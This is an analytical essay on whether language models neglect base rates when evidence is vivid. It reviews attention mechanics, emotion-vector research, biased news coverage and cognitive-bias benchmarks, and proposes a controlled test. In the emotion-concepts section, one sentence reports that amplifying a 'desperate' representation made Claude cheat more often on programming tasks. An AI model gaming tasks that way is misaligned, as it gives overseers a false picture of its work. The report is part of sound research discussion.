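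Models may have this difficulty even without exaggeration. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models assessed emergency patients no better when given the whole conversation than when given only the opening complaint.

### When nobody states the prevalence

Unlike the mammography problem, most of the exam cases and patients' messages state no prevalence, so a model has to supply its own estimate, as it does for Adam's field of study.

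Doctors find this hard too. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 practitioners, mostly physicians, about realistic patients. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, while the evidence supported 3% to 9%. They also overestimated the risk before any test, so part of the error came from starting with too high a base rate.

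In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same five cases. After a negative test, its estimates were more accurate than the practitioners' in all five. After a positive test, they were more accurate in two cases, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. GPT-4 thus lost much of its advantage when it had to weigh an alarming result against a low base rate.

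A model's estimate of how common a disease is presumably comes from its training text. To test how well text alone could support diagnosis, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, wrote a simple program that applied Bayes' rule to counts from the text used to train OLMo, a small model. The program took the base rate of a disease from how often its name appeared, and the likelihood of a symptom from how often the symptom appeared near that name. On 719 diagnosis questions with five options each, the program was right 46.7% of the time and OLMo 44.1%.

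That doesn't mean OLMo was counting words. OLMo and the word counts were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only a little more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. It does show that word counts contain useful medical information, but they aren't the same as prevalence, because people write more about some diseases than others. A model that relied on them would overestimate how common rare but often discussed diseases are, the kind of error that availability causes in people.

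GPT-5.4, acting as a doctor, was much less accurate on the rarest third of 49 diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) attributes this to those diseases appearing less often in medical text. However, a doctor who knew the true prevalence of every disease would also miss more of the rare ones, since a rare disease needs stronger evidence before it becomes the most likely diagnosis. A better test of the paper's explanation would use rare diseases that are often written about and common ones that few people write about.

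## How attention differs in people and in language models

A doctor and a language model can both give an alarming test result too much weight, but they may do so for different reasons. Nisbett and Ross's argument about vividness relied partly on the fact that people can't attend to everything and forget most of what they read. Language models also have a mechanism called attention, but it is a calculation that works quite differently from human attention.

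### From noticing to remembering

In people, a conspicuous detail can gain influence at several points. They attend to only part of what is in front of them and are more likely to notice something striking, which is the step that Taylor and Fiske's seating experiments concern. They then remember best what they noticed. When they make a judgement later, they rely on what comes to mind, which is the subject of research on availability.

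Tversky and Kahneman tested availability with recordings of 39 names. Each recording named 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones, so famous names made up 59% of what they recalled but only 49% of the list. Another 99 listeners judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

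Tversky and Kahneman expected drama to have the same effect as fame. They imagined a clinician for whom patients who attempted suicide are easier to remember than depressed patients who didn't, and who therefore overestimates the risk for the next depressed patient. But not all such errors are large. In another of their experiments, people heard pairs of personality traits between one and four times and judged how often each pair had occurred. Their answers were generally accurate, with only a slight bias towards pairs that go together naturally, such as "selfish" and "greedy".

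Striking things are not always easier to remember. In *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, McDaniel and Einstein (1986) compared memory for bizarre and ordinary mental images. A dog riding a bicycle would be bizarre, for instance, while a dog chasing one would be ordinary. People remembered the bizarre images better when a list contained both kinds, but not when one group had only bizarre images and another had only ordinary ones.

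McDaniel and Einstein concluded that their results did not fit the obvious explanation, that bizarre images draw attention away from ordinary ones in the same list. In their last experiment, a list of only bizarre images had an advantage if people went on to learn some ordinary images before the test. Those ordinary images came too late to affect how much attention people had paid to the first list, so the bizarre images presumably stood out when people tried to recall them.

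By this reasoning, the story about the brother-in-law's Volvo should be easier to remember among repair statistics than among other people's stories about their cars. But Shedler and Manis's experiment with mock jurors suggested that details people remember better don't necessarily influence their judgments more.

### How a transformer weighs its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token, the network computes three vectors, or lists of numbers. The query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the content the token can pass on.

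Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, give the standard formula for the weights. Written for one query q and the key kⱼ of token j, it has two steps:

scoreⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same positions of the two vectors and adding up the results, so the score is high when the query and key match well. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector, stops scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The second step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 100%. The network then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results.

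If 100 tokens have equal scores, each gets 1% of the weight. Raising one token's score by 2 multiplies its exponential by e², or about 7.39. Its weight becomes 7.39 / (99 + 7.39), or about 7%, and each of the others falls to 0.94%. If ten tokens get the same increase, each gets 4.5%.

Attention in a transformer is therefore limited in that one token can gain weight only if others lose it. But a model makes this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its layers. Even the small Llama 3.2 1B has 32 heads in each of 16 layers, which gives 512 sets of weights for every token. A statistic with little weight in one head can have a lot in another.

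The model can also draw on the whole prompt each time it produces a new token, whereas someone trying to remember last week's survey no longer has it in view. But some systems save memory by discarding stored information about tokens that have received little attention, and they could lose a dull statistic. Dangal and Shakya warn that these systems may discard tokens that still matter.

The formula has no term for vividness. The word "explosive" gets more weight than "strong" only if training has produced keys and queries that make it a better match. The match also depends on the task. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same claims and evidence with different instructions, and found that the instructions changed which evidence the models used. Transformer attention is therefore more like a judgement of relevance than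 a reaction to whatever stands out, although the judgement can be wrong, as the numbers in SaliTrap showed.

### Rival statements, length and position

Because attention weights are shares of a fixed total, a short passage that resembles the evidence can reduce the evidence's weight more than a long passage that doesn't. Suppose one token has a score of 5 and 99 others have scores of 0. The first token gets 60% of the weight. Adding 900 tokens with scores of −5 lowers its share only to 59%, but adding one token with a score of 5 instead lowers it to 37%.

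Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small open models retrieve a fact from a prompt. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Padding the prompt with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence hardly affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens. When the padding consisted of similar statements about secret codes, its accuracy on prompts of 8,000 tokens or more fell to between 11% and 21%.

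Statements that gave the river a different code caused most of the loss in accuracy. The longest prompts contained about 50 of these, and nothing marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions lower accuracy, but not that the models handled them badly. In prompts of up to 2,000 tokens with no contradictions, the models were at least 97% accurate, even when the prompts included similar statements about other things.

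Researchers disagree about whether a long context harms performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that it does, even when a model can retrieve all the relevant information. Part of the evidence comes from hiding the extra tokens from the model's attention while leaving a gap where they had been. Liu found that hiding padding this way lowered retrieval accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did no harm. The gap itself therefore seems to cause much of the problem, at least in retrieval. But visible padding can also do harm. Blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on exam questions from 59% to 36% at about 4,000 tokens.

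A document's position in the prompt can matter too. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the document it needed was in the middle. They repeated this kind of test on newer models, placing the relevant document in each of five positions in a set of 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions.

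Most of the models still did slightly better when the relevant document came first or last. In two DeepSeek models, accuracy depended less on the document's position when the model reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents when it answered without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning could help when a story and a survey disagree, whichever comes first.

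Order can still matter despite these small gaps. In a multiple-choice test in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 21 points depending on which letter marked the correct answer, compared with 4 points in English. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that position effects vary with the model, the task and the length of the text. An experimenter who always put the vivid story last could mistake an effect of position for one of vividness.

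### Why a high weight may mean little

Language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, so researchers can't measure a detail's influence simply by reading off its attention weight. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this "attention sink" is useful because it stops a model from mixing information from different tokens too much.

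An attention sink can receive a lot of weight but contribute little, because its contribution also depends on its value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. Suppose the first token has 60% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, while a statistic has 7% of the weight and a value vector of length 1. The statistic contributes slightly more (0.07 versus 0.06). Later layers can amplify either contribution or make no use of it.

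Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before chatbots became popular. Dangal and Shakya describe work by Jain and Wallace, who found that altering the attention weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the finding did not entirely rule out attention as an explanation.

Dangal and Shakya tried a similar intervention on four small base models, raising the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. These tokens' share of attention rose by 16% to 24% in the models they checked, but the change brought no clear overall benefit in any of the four and may have harmed the largest. The rise was small, perhaps because so many tokens received the same boost, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only over a distance of five tokens. The result also concerns words like "of" and "the", so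 it may not apply to a patient's symptoms.

They also argue that models whose attention fades faster with distance are not worse at retrieving information, but their own results don't support this. Attention faded fastest in GPT-2, more slowly in Llama 3.2 1B and slowest in OPT-1.3B. When the models had to retrieve a name from 80 tokens earlier, GPT-2 succeeded 10% of the time, Llama 58.5% and OPT 84%, which is the order we would expect if faster fading made retrieval worse. With only three models, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

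In Liu's experiment, attention to the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly each model did, while length explained at most 8%. But in prompts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so attention may mostly have reflected whether the prompt contained a contradiction. Liu didn't alter the attention weights, so the experiment can't show that the loss of attention caused the errors.

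### Vivid wording and emotion-like representations

Vividness could affect a model's answer in two ways. The wording of the prompt could change how the model processes a particular detail. Before the model receives a prompt, its training text could also have distorted its estimate of how common something is.

Limited memory can't easily explain an effect of wording, because the model still has the dull facts in its prompt. But a model that learned from human writing might also have learned how people react to frightening or moving language. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such reactions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They found a characteristic pattern of internal activity, or vector, for each emotion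 by comparing the model's activity on that emotion's stories with its average across all the emotions.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The test made the facts more alarming but kept the wording dull, which is almost the reverse of a vividness experiment, so it doesn't show whether a more colourful description of the same dose would have the same effect.

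The researchers then strengthened particular vectors while the model chose between activities, and rated the activities with the Elo system used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that is enough for an activity to win about 77% of the time against one it had been level with. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, adds that strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly.

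These representations are better evidence than the distress ratings in Raiyan's donation experiments, because the researchers changed them directly and saw the model's behaviour change. But they tested the model's preferences and conduct, not its use of base rates. Vivid wording could cause base-rate neglect in this way only if it activated the vectors when the facts stayed the same, and if the vectors changed how the model combined a detail with a base rate. A frightened person may worry more about a positive test and still estimate the risk correctly, and the same could be true of a model with an active "afraid" vector.

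### Dramatic events in training text

Models learn from text that reports dramatic events far out of proportion to how often they happen. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. It includes the 12 leading causes as well as homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Ara's *What do we die of?*, a newspaper article about the comparison, gives these figures:

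| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 4.1% (*New York Times*) |
| Terrorism | Less than 0.001% | 18% (*New York Times*) |
| Homicide | Less than 1% | 52% (Fox News) |

Terrorism's share of the coverage was therefore more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Owen Shen, a student, found a similar imbalance in 2018. According to Nieman Lab (2019), the news Shen studied over-represented terrorism by a factor of about 3,900 and homicide by a factor of about 31, and under-represented heart disease by a factor of ten. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) attributes the imbalance to news covering what is out of the ordinary.

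A model that estimated frequency by counting mentions would badly overestimate how common terrorism is. But training text also includes health statistics, encyclopaedias and many sentences stating that heart disease is the leading cause of death. To predict those sentences correctly, a model needs something closer to the real frequencies. A newspaper reader has access to the same statistics but is unlikely to remember many of them.

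The evidence on models' own estimates is mixed. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, cite Manvi and colleagues' finding that models were good at ranking places by objective measures such as population density and infant mortality, but rated poorer regions lower on subjective qualities such as morality and intelligence. Scholten and colleagues also cite research in which models were three to six times as likely to associate "he" as "she" with high-status professions such as doctor, a larger imbalance than employment statistics show.

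These associations differ from frequency estimates. A model might associate doctors mainly with men and still give the right figure when asked what share of doctors are women. The problem is that it could still use the association when nobody asks for the figure. GPT-4o may have done something similar when it worked out what Adam, the graduate student, was studying. It used a much higher base rate than the one it gave when asked directly.

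### Taking a sample at face value

Scholten and colleagues call a broader version of this problem "metacognitive myopia". The psychologist Klaus Fiedler developed the idea to explain why people use the information in front of them fairly accurately but rarely ask where it came from. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models have the same weakness because they can't adequately monitor the quality of their information or control its influence.

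For example, many websites may copy one article, and a model that learns from all of them may treat the copies as independent confirmation. Scholten and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. Developers remove many duplicates before training, but rewritten versions are harder to detect.

The theory suits language models because it doesn't depend on limited attention or memory. A biased sample could mislead a model even when every word of it is available. The theory also fits the experiment with the atypical prison guard.

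The paper lists base-rate neglect as one of five symptoms, but uses the term more loosely than is usual in discussions of Bayes' rule. In one example, a governing party gets about twice as much coverage as the opposition. Suppose the government has 20 favourable and 10 unfavourable reports, and the opposition has 10 favourable and 5 unfavourable. Two-thirds of the reports are favourable in each case. But a model has more reports to draw on for the government, whether it is asked for the parties' advantages or their disadvantages. The government could look better or worse than the opposition depending on the question. This would be an error, but it comes from counting reports instead of comparing proportions, and a model with a base-rate weight of 1 could still make it.

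However, the theory doesn't explain the Jason problem very well. The prompt included the correct base rate, so taking it at face value should have helped GPT-4o, but the model barely used the figure until Li and Rui reworded the question.

The claim that models lack monitoring also seems too strong. Scholten and colleagues themselves cite a study by Kadavath and colleagues in which a model predicted fairly accurately whether it could answer familiar kinds of question. In SaliTrap, models often pointed out an impossible premise and then did the task anyway, which looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring. Scholten and colleagues present no new experiments and describe two of their five symptoms as exploratory predictions. For now, their paper is more useful as a list of errors to test for than as an explanation of base-rate neglect.

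### Where people and models should differ

If human memory and transformer attention work as described here, some changes to a task should affect people and models differently.

| Change to the task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Put a long neutral passage between the evidence and the question | Distinctive details gain influence as people forget dull ones | Little change while all the evidence remains in the prompt |
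| Surround a vivid case with other vivid cases instead of dull ones | The case becomes harder to recall | Recall stays close to perfect |
| Add a dull sentence that contradicts the base rate | The effect depends on whether people notice and remember it | A large effect, even if the sentence is inconspicuous |
| Ask about the same subject a week later, in a new conversation | The vivid story may still have some influence | No influence, unless the system saved the story or trained on it |
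| Ask how common a dramatic event is without giving figures | Overestimates that follow news coverage | Smaller errors when published statistics are common, and larger ones when text describes cases but rarely counts them |

The prediction about neutral passages is the most likely to hold for models, since Liu has tested something similar, though only with very simple facts. The prediction about frequency estimates is the least certain, because a model may have learned a statistic and still not use it.

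People should also behave more like models if they can reread the evidence while they answer. If a vivid story influences them just as much with the page in front of them, forgetting can't be the main reason. Forgetting also wouldn't explain why a model gave a story too much weight with the survey still in its prompt. The explanation would have to be something else, such as the story's apparent relevance or a learned emotional reaction.

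## How to test vividness separately from relevance

Most experiments on models have changed the wording of a detail and the facts it contains at the same time. A better test would change them separately, and a few thousand prompts would be enough to run it.

### Eighteen versions of one question

Each prompt states how common a gearbox fault is, describes a noise that one car made, and asks for the probability that this car has the fault. Three things vary:

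- The base rate is 5%, 20% or 50%.
- The likelihood ratio of the noise is 1, 4 or 16.
- The description of the noise is plain or vivid.

Combining these in every possible way gives 18 prompts. The correct answers range from 5% to 94%, so vivid wording has some room to move the model's answers in either direction.

The plain description might be "In second gear, the gearbox made a loud and continuous grinding noise", and the vivid one "In second gear, the gearbox howled like a shovel dragged over gravel". Both have twelve words. But a howl may sound worse than grinding, and a worse noise could be stronger evidence of a fault. Taylor and Thompson found this kind of confound in experiments on case histories. An experimenter can remove it by stating in the prompt that 80% of cars with the fault and 20% of cars without it make exactly this noise. The likelihood ratio is then 4 with either description.

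Before using the sentences, the experimenter should ask some people to rate them, to confirm that the vivid one really is more vivid.

### Why one pair of answers isn't enough

Suppose that 5% of cars have the fault and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the correct answer is 17%. A model answers 18% after the plain description and 35% after the vivid one. Converted to odds, these answers are 0.22 and 0.54, so vividness had the same effect as multiplying the likelihood ratio by about 2.45, from 4 to nearly 10. This would be a very large effect compared with the human benchmark for vivid wording, which would raise the answer from 18% to only about 20% or 21%.

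These two answers aren't enough to tell whether the wording made the model give the base rate less weight, made it give the noise more weight, or pushed its answer towards "faulty" regardless of the evidence. The table shows how each effect would change the answers in four of the nine combinations of base rate and likelihood ratio.

| | 5% faulty, ratio 4 | 50% faulty, ratio 4 | 5% faulty, ratio 1 | 50% faulty, ratio 1 |
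|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 18% | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Vivid wording reduces the weight on the base rate | 35% | 80% | 11% | 50% |
| Vivid wording increases the weight on the noise | 35% | 91% | 5% | 50% |
| Vivid wording pushes towards "faulty" | 35% | 91% | 11% | 71% |

All three explanations predict 35% in the first column, but their predictions differ elsewhere. The last column is the clearest test for a general push because the base rate is even and the noise is uninformative, so the weight given to either one can't affect the answer.

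### Estimating the weights by regression

A regression uses all 18 prompts at once. It extends the weighted form of Bayes' rule with a variable V, which is 1 for vivid wording and 0 for plain:

log odds of the answer = c + a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio + V × (c′ + a′ × log prior odds + b′ × log likelihood ratio)

Here a and b are the weights under plain wording, a′ and b′ are the changes that vivid wording makes to them, and the constant c′ is the general push. Under the three explanations in the table, the regression would give an a′ of about −0.3, a b′ of about 0.65, or a c′ of about 0.9, with the other two changes at zero.

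When testing for vividness, the change in a model's base-rate weight between wordings matters more than the weight itself. Suppose one model's weight is 0.3 with both wordings, while another's falls from 1 to 0.7 when the wording is vivid. The first model makes the bigger error, but vividness affects only the second. If a study reported only how far each model's answers were from Bayes' rule, the first model would wrongly appear more affected by vividness.

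Economists have used the simpler regression, without V, on people. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports a weight of 0.68 on the prior and 2.2 on the evidence. A buyer with those weights would put the chance that the grinding car is faulty at 74%. But the regression used people's reported priors, and random error in such reports tends to pull the estimated weight on the prior towards zero, so careless reporting can look like base-rate neglect. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses the true prior to correct for these errors. The gearbox test mostly avoids the problem because the prompt states the base rate.

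*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much weight language models give to the prior and to new evidence. A wheel of fortune set the chance of each of two urns being used, a ball came out of one, and the model judged which urn it came from. All the well-known models the paper describes, which are now several generations old, gave much more weight to the prior than to the ball. Li and Rui found the opposite with Jason the professor, which suggests that models don't neglect base rates in general, and that something about a personal description makes them do so. However, the published chart scales each weight by the average person's, so the result may partly mean that models rely on priors more than people do.

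Answers of 0% and 100% are hard to analyze because their log odds are infinite. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models asked for a single probability tend to answer near the ends of the scale. An experimenter can replace 0% and 100% with 0.5% and 99.5%, then check whether other replacements lead to the same conclusion.

### Keeping everything else the same

The vivid and plain descriptions should have the same length and appear in the same place, since both can affect a model's answer. The noise should come before the base rate in half of the prompts and after it in the other half. Both descriptions should also come from the same source. *Hearsay or Fact?* compares how models respond to the same information presented as something they learned and as something someone said. Responding differently is partly justified because hearsay is weaker evidence, but it would confound a test of vividness.

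Some prompts should include a vivid detail that has nothing to do with gearboxes, such as the seller's story about driving a newborn daughter home. The model's answer should stay at the base rate. If it moves, the experimenter can try a dull version of the same story to check whether any extra sentence would move it. Neither version should contain words like "broken", because the model might respond to the word rather than the story.

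A model may have learned in training how often real gearboxes fail, so the experimenter could instead invent an unfamiliar machine, such as a grain dryer with a "Morrow valve", and make up its fault rate. Testing about ten invented machines would show whether the result depends on the choice of machine. The experimenter should keep some of them unpublished, since published test questions tend to end up in training data.

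The test should also describe the base rate vividly. Instead of stating that 5% of the cars are faulty, the prompt could describe a car park where 95 gearboxes purr and five chew themselves to scrap. If the model gives more weight to any information described vividly, it should rely more on the base rate, and its answer might fall from 18% to perhaps 10%. If violent imagery makes a fault seem more likely, the answer should rise. Vividly describing a reassuring sign, such as a gear change as smooth as butter, would test the same distinction using evidence against a fault.

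Models should answer both immediately and after reasoning. When the prompt supplies every number, a model that reasons will probably write out Bayes' rule and answer correctly with either description. That would be a success, but ordinary prompts rarely supply a likelihood ratio, so the test also needs a version without the 80% and 20% figures.

The model should answer with a probability. If it could only choose between "faulty" and "sound", it would presumably choose "sound" at both 18% and 35%, and the effect would not show. Shavit shows that such a choice also hides a second error, treating a noise as a better sign of a fault merely because many cars make it. More elaborate formats are not necessarily better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) covers formats in which a model gives several weighted estimates, or a starting figure and a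 final one, and its title indicates that asking for several estimates does not reliably remove bias. The format should be the same for vivid and plain prompts.

### How many answers count as evidence

A single pair of sentences isn't enough, because the model's answers may depend on particular words, such as "howled" or "shovel", rather than on vividness. With ten inventions, four pairs of sentences for each and five runs of every prompt, each model gives 3,600 answers, or 7,200 if every prompt is run both with and without reasoning. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they don't add new evidence about vividness. The sample for testing vividness is the 40 pairs of sentences, which come from only ten inventions.

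The sample size for a claim about language models in general is the number of models tested. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analyses more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models to 220 scenarios written by psychologists. It reports answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. When models differ this much, testing more of them is more useful than asking the same ones again, as the spread in Raiyan's donation experiments also showed.

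Related models should not count as fully independent either. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 35 models, some of them versions of the same base model, and used a regression that accounts for these relationships.

### Asking what the noise means

In the version without the 80% and 20% figures, the model has to estimate how strongly the noise indicates a fault. The experimenter can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many of 100 faulty cars would make the noise and how many of 100 cars without the fault would.

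Suppose the model answers 80 and 20 for the plain description, but 80 and 8 for the vivid one. Its likelihood ratio has risen from 4 to 10, and Bayes' rule then gives 34%, very close to the 35% answer that looked like a mistake. The vivid wording would have changed the model's likelihood estimates, and the model would have combined them correctly with the base rate. The new estimates might even be reasonable, since a gearbox that howls may well be in worse condition than one that grinds. If the prompt supplies the likelihoods, however, vivid wording is no reason for the model's answer to change.

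### The surgeon study

The doctor-and-nurse experiment by Vitali and Banaji shows why this separate question is necessary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each completed it 420 times. Half of the trials began with the models estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the other half ended with that estimate. The human answers came from 294 people in a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues.

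| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the doctor, before the clue | 70% | 72% | 64% |
| Chance that the man is the doctor, if he performed surgery | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Chance that the woman is the doctor, if she performed surgery | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Share of answers stating that no nurses perform surgery | 35% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-4o treated surgery as proof of being a doctor, so the base rate should have had no effect on its answers, which were 96% for the man and 95% for the woman. Many people thought that some nurses perform surgery, and their median likelihood ratio was about 3.3. If GPT-4o had used that ratio with its own starting figure of 72%, it should have answered 89% for the man and 56% for the woman. Comparing its answers with those figures makes it look as if GPT-4o severely neglected the base rate.

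A base-rate weight is meaningless here. Claude answered 98% for the man and 99% for the woman, and that one-point difference alone would produce a weight of about −0.6, as if Claude had used the base rate backwards. Near the top of the scale, one percentage point can double the odds, so a good test needs clues that leave real doubt.

The order of the questions also mattered. Claude answered 100% in all 210 trials when it estimated the surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o changed in the opposite direction, with a median of 95% when it estimated the rates first and 99% when it estimated them last. The question about likelihoods therefore belongs in a separate conversation.

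A model may not use the belief it states. Vitali and Banaji ran a second experiment about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. The clue was that one of them had talked to air traffic control. Both models nearly always said that no flight attendants do this, so they should have been certain that whoever did was the pilot. But the average probability GPT-4o gave for this was 98% when the man had made the call and 92% when the woman had. Claude's averages were 99% and 95%. The base rate still had some influence, although the models' stated beliefs implied that it should have had none.

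### Why social groups make poor test cases

Base rates about men and women raise another problem. Claude's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 50% when this question came first, but 71% when it came after the question about surgery. The 50% answer alone doesn't show whether Claude estimated the base rate poorly or had learned in training not to guess people's jobs from their sex.

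Vitali and Banaji also asked who is more likely to be a doctor if a man and a woman have both performed surgery. In their first pilot study, both models always answered "equally likely", as did 93% of people. The models and people then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair, just, accurate and intelligent someone was for thinking the man was more likely to be a doctor. The average rating was 2.3 from people, 1.8 from GPT-4o and 1.0, the lowest possible, from Claude.

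In the experiment with pilots, the models made their own judgements about the pilot and the flight attendant just before rating the person who used a base rate. They were again very critical of this person, even though they had just used a base rate themselves, which Vitali and Banaji call "Bayesian hypocrisy".

The accusation is more convincing for people than for models. About two-thirds of the people in the surgery experiment thought that some nurses perform surgery, so the surgeon's sex should have made a difference to them. The models' own figures imply that anyone who performs surgery is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors, and the person the models criticised was wrong.

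Still, Claude also gave the lowest possible score for fairness, which seems harsh for a factual mistake and may reflect its training. Developers may have good reasons to want a model that doesn't judge individuals by their sex. An experimenter who wants to measure how a model weighs base rates should use a topic like grain dryers, where fairness isn't an issue.

### What *CogBias* measures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on their benchmark *CogBias*, which seems at first to contain the right kind of test. They define one of its four families of bias, "Information Processing & Salience", as biases in which the form of information affects judgement independently of its content.

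The salience items that were run measure only the effect of order, since nothing in them is more vivid than anything else. A model compared two chatbots' answers to the same question, then compared them again in reverse order. It counted as biased if it chose whichever answer came first both times. GPT-4o-mini did this for 30% of 100 pairs, Llama for 56% and Qwen for 66%. Choosing at random would give 25%, so GPT-4o-mini's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

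Huang and colleagues list availability among the biases that the benchmark does not cover, but one of their example prompts is an availability item from the dataset they used for another family, "Judgment & Decision". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) describes how such items work. The model estimates the chance of an outcome, with or without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. In the *CogBias* example, a company plans to launch an eco-friendly line of cleaning products, and the added sentence reports that a competitor's similar line recently raised its market share by 25%.

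This is almost the reverse of a vividness test, because the added sentence is dull but contains new and relevant information. A higher estimate may therefore be reasonable. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses a more striking example that competes with a base rate. But the model only chooses one of three options, so we can't tell how much weight it gave to the example or the base rate.

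*CogBias* gives no separate result for availability. Across the whole judgement family, the added material lowered the models' answers by an average of 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 percentage points. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine 30 kinds of bias. Some of the added material should raise an estimate and some should lower it, so large effects could cancel out. The models also had to answer in steps of ten points, which is too coarse to detect a change from 5% to 11%.

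The dataset has some of the features a good test needs. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), it contains 200 scenarios from 25 industries, and each item has a matching control. But neither the dataset nor *CogBias* varies the base rate and the likelihood ratio independently, so we can't estimate the two weights from the results.

### Whether the mitigation worked

Huang and colleagues first tried telling the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts, but accuracy on the judgement items fell by 4.4 percentage points. A similar instruction to ignore the order of the answers had almost no effect on the salience items.

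They then looked for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. For the salience family, they added one of two pieces of guidance to each prompt. Both said that vivid events are easier to recall. One also said that such events often feel likelier than they are, and the other that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to how common something is. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which guidance a prompt contained, with about 98% accuracy. Because the facts in the two prompts were the same, this shows that the models' activity reflected the difference in guidance, but not that the models process vivid facts differently from plain ones.

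Finally, Huang and colleagues used the difference in internal activity to steer the models away from bias, and report reductions of 26% to 32%. But random changes of the same size worked about as well. In Llama, steering lowered the bias score for salience by 0.116, and random changes lowered it by 0.087. None of the eight comparisons in their table was statistically significant, and random changes did slightly better in three of them, which contradicts their conclusion that the method "consistently" outperforms random changes.

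The steering may have reduced bias by damaging the models. A model that can no longer answer simple questions may look unbiased only because its answers no longer depend on the prompt. In an early check, a steering strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on questions such as the capital of France from 100% to 6.7%. The large reductions in Llama's bias required strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. Later tests found almost no harm to Llama, but they used a strength of only 0.1, which reduced its bias by 5% to 9%.

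### Reading the results

The gearbox test could come out in several ways, and more than one of these results could occur together.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The base-rate weight is well below 1 with both wordings | The model neglects base rates, but vividness isn't the cause |
| Vivid wording lowers the base-rate weight | The vivid detail displaces the base rate, as Nisbett and Ross's argument would suggest |
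| Vivid wording raises the weight on the detail | The model exaggerates real evidence but isn't misled by worthless details |
| Vivid wording raises every answer, even when the detail is worthless | The wording pushes the model towards the alarming outcome, whatever the evidence |
| The effect appears only when the prompt omits the likelihood ratio, and the model's own estimates account for it | Vividness changes what the model believes about the detail, which may be reasonable |
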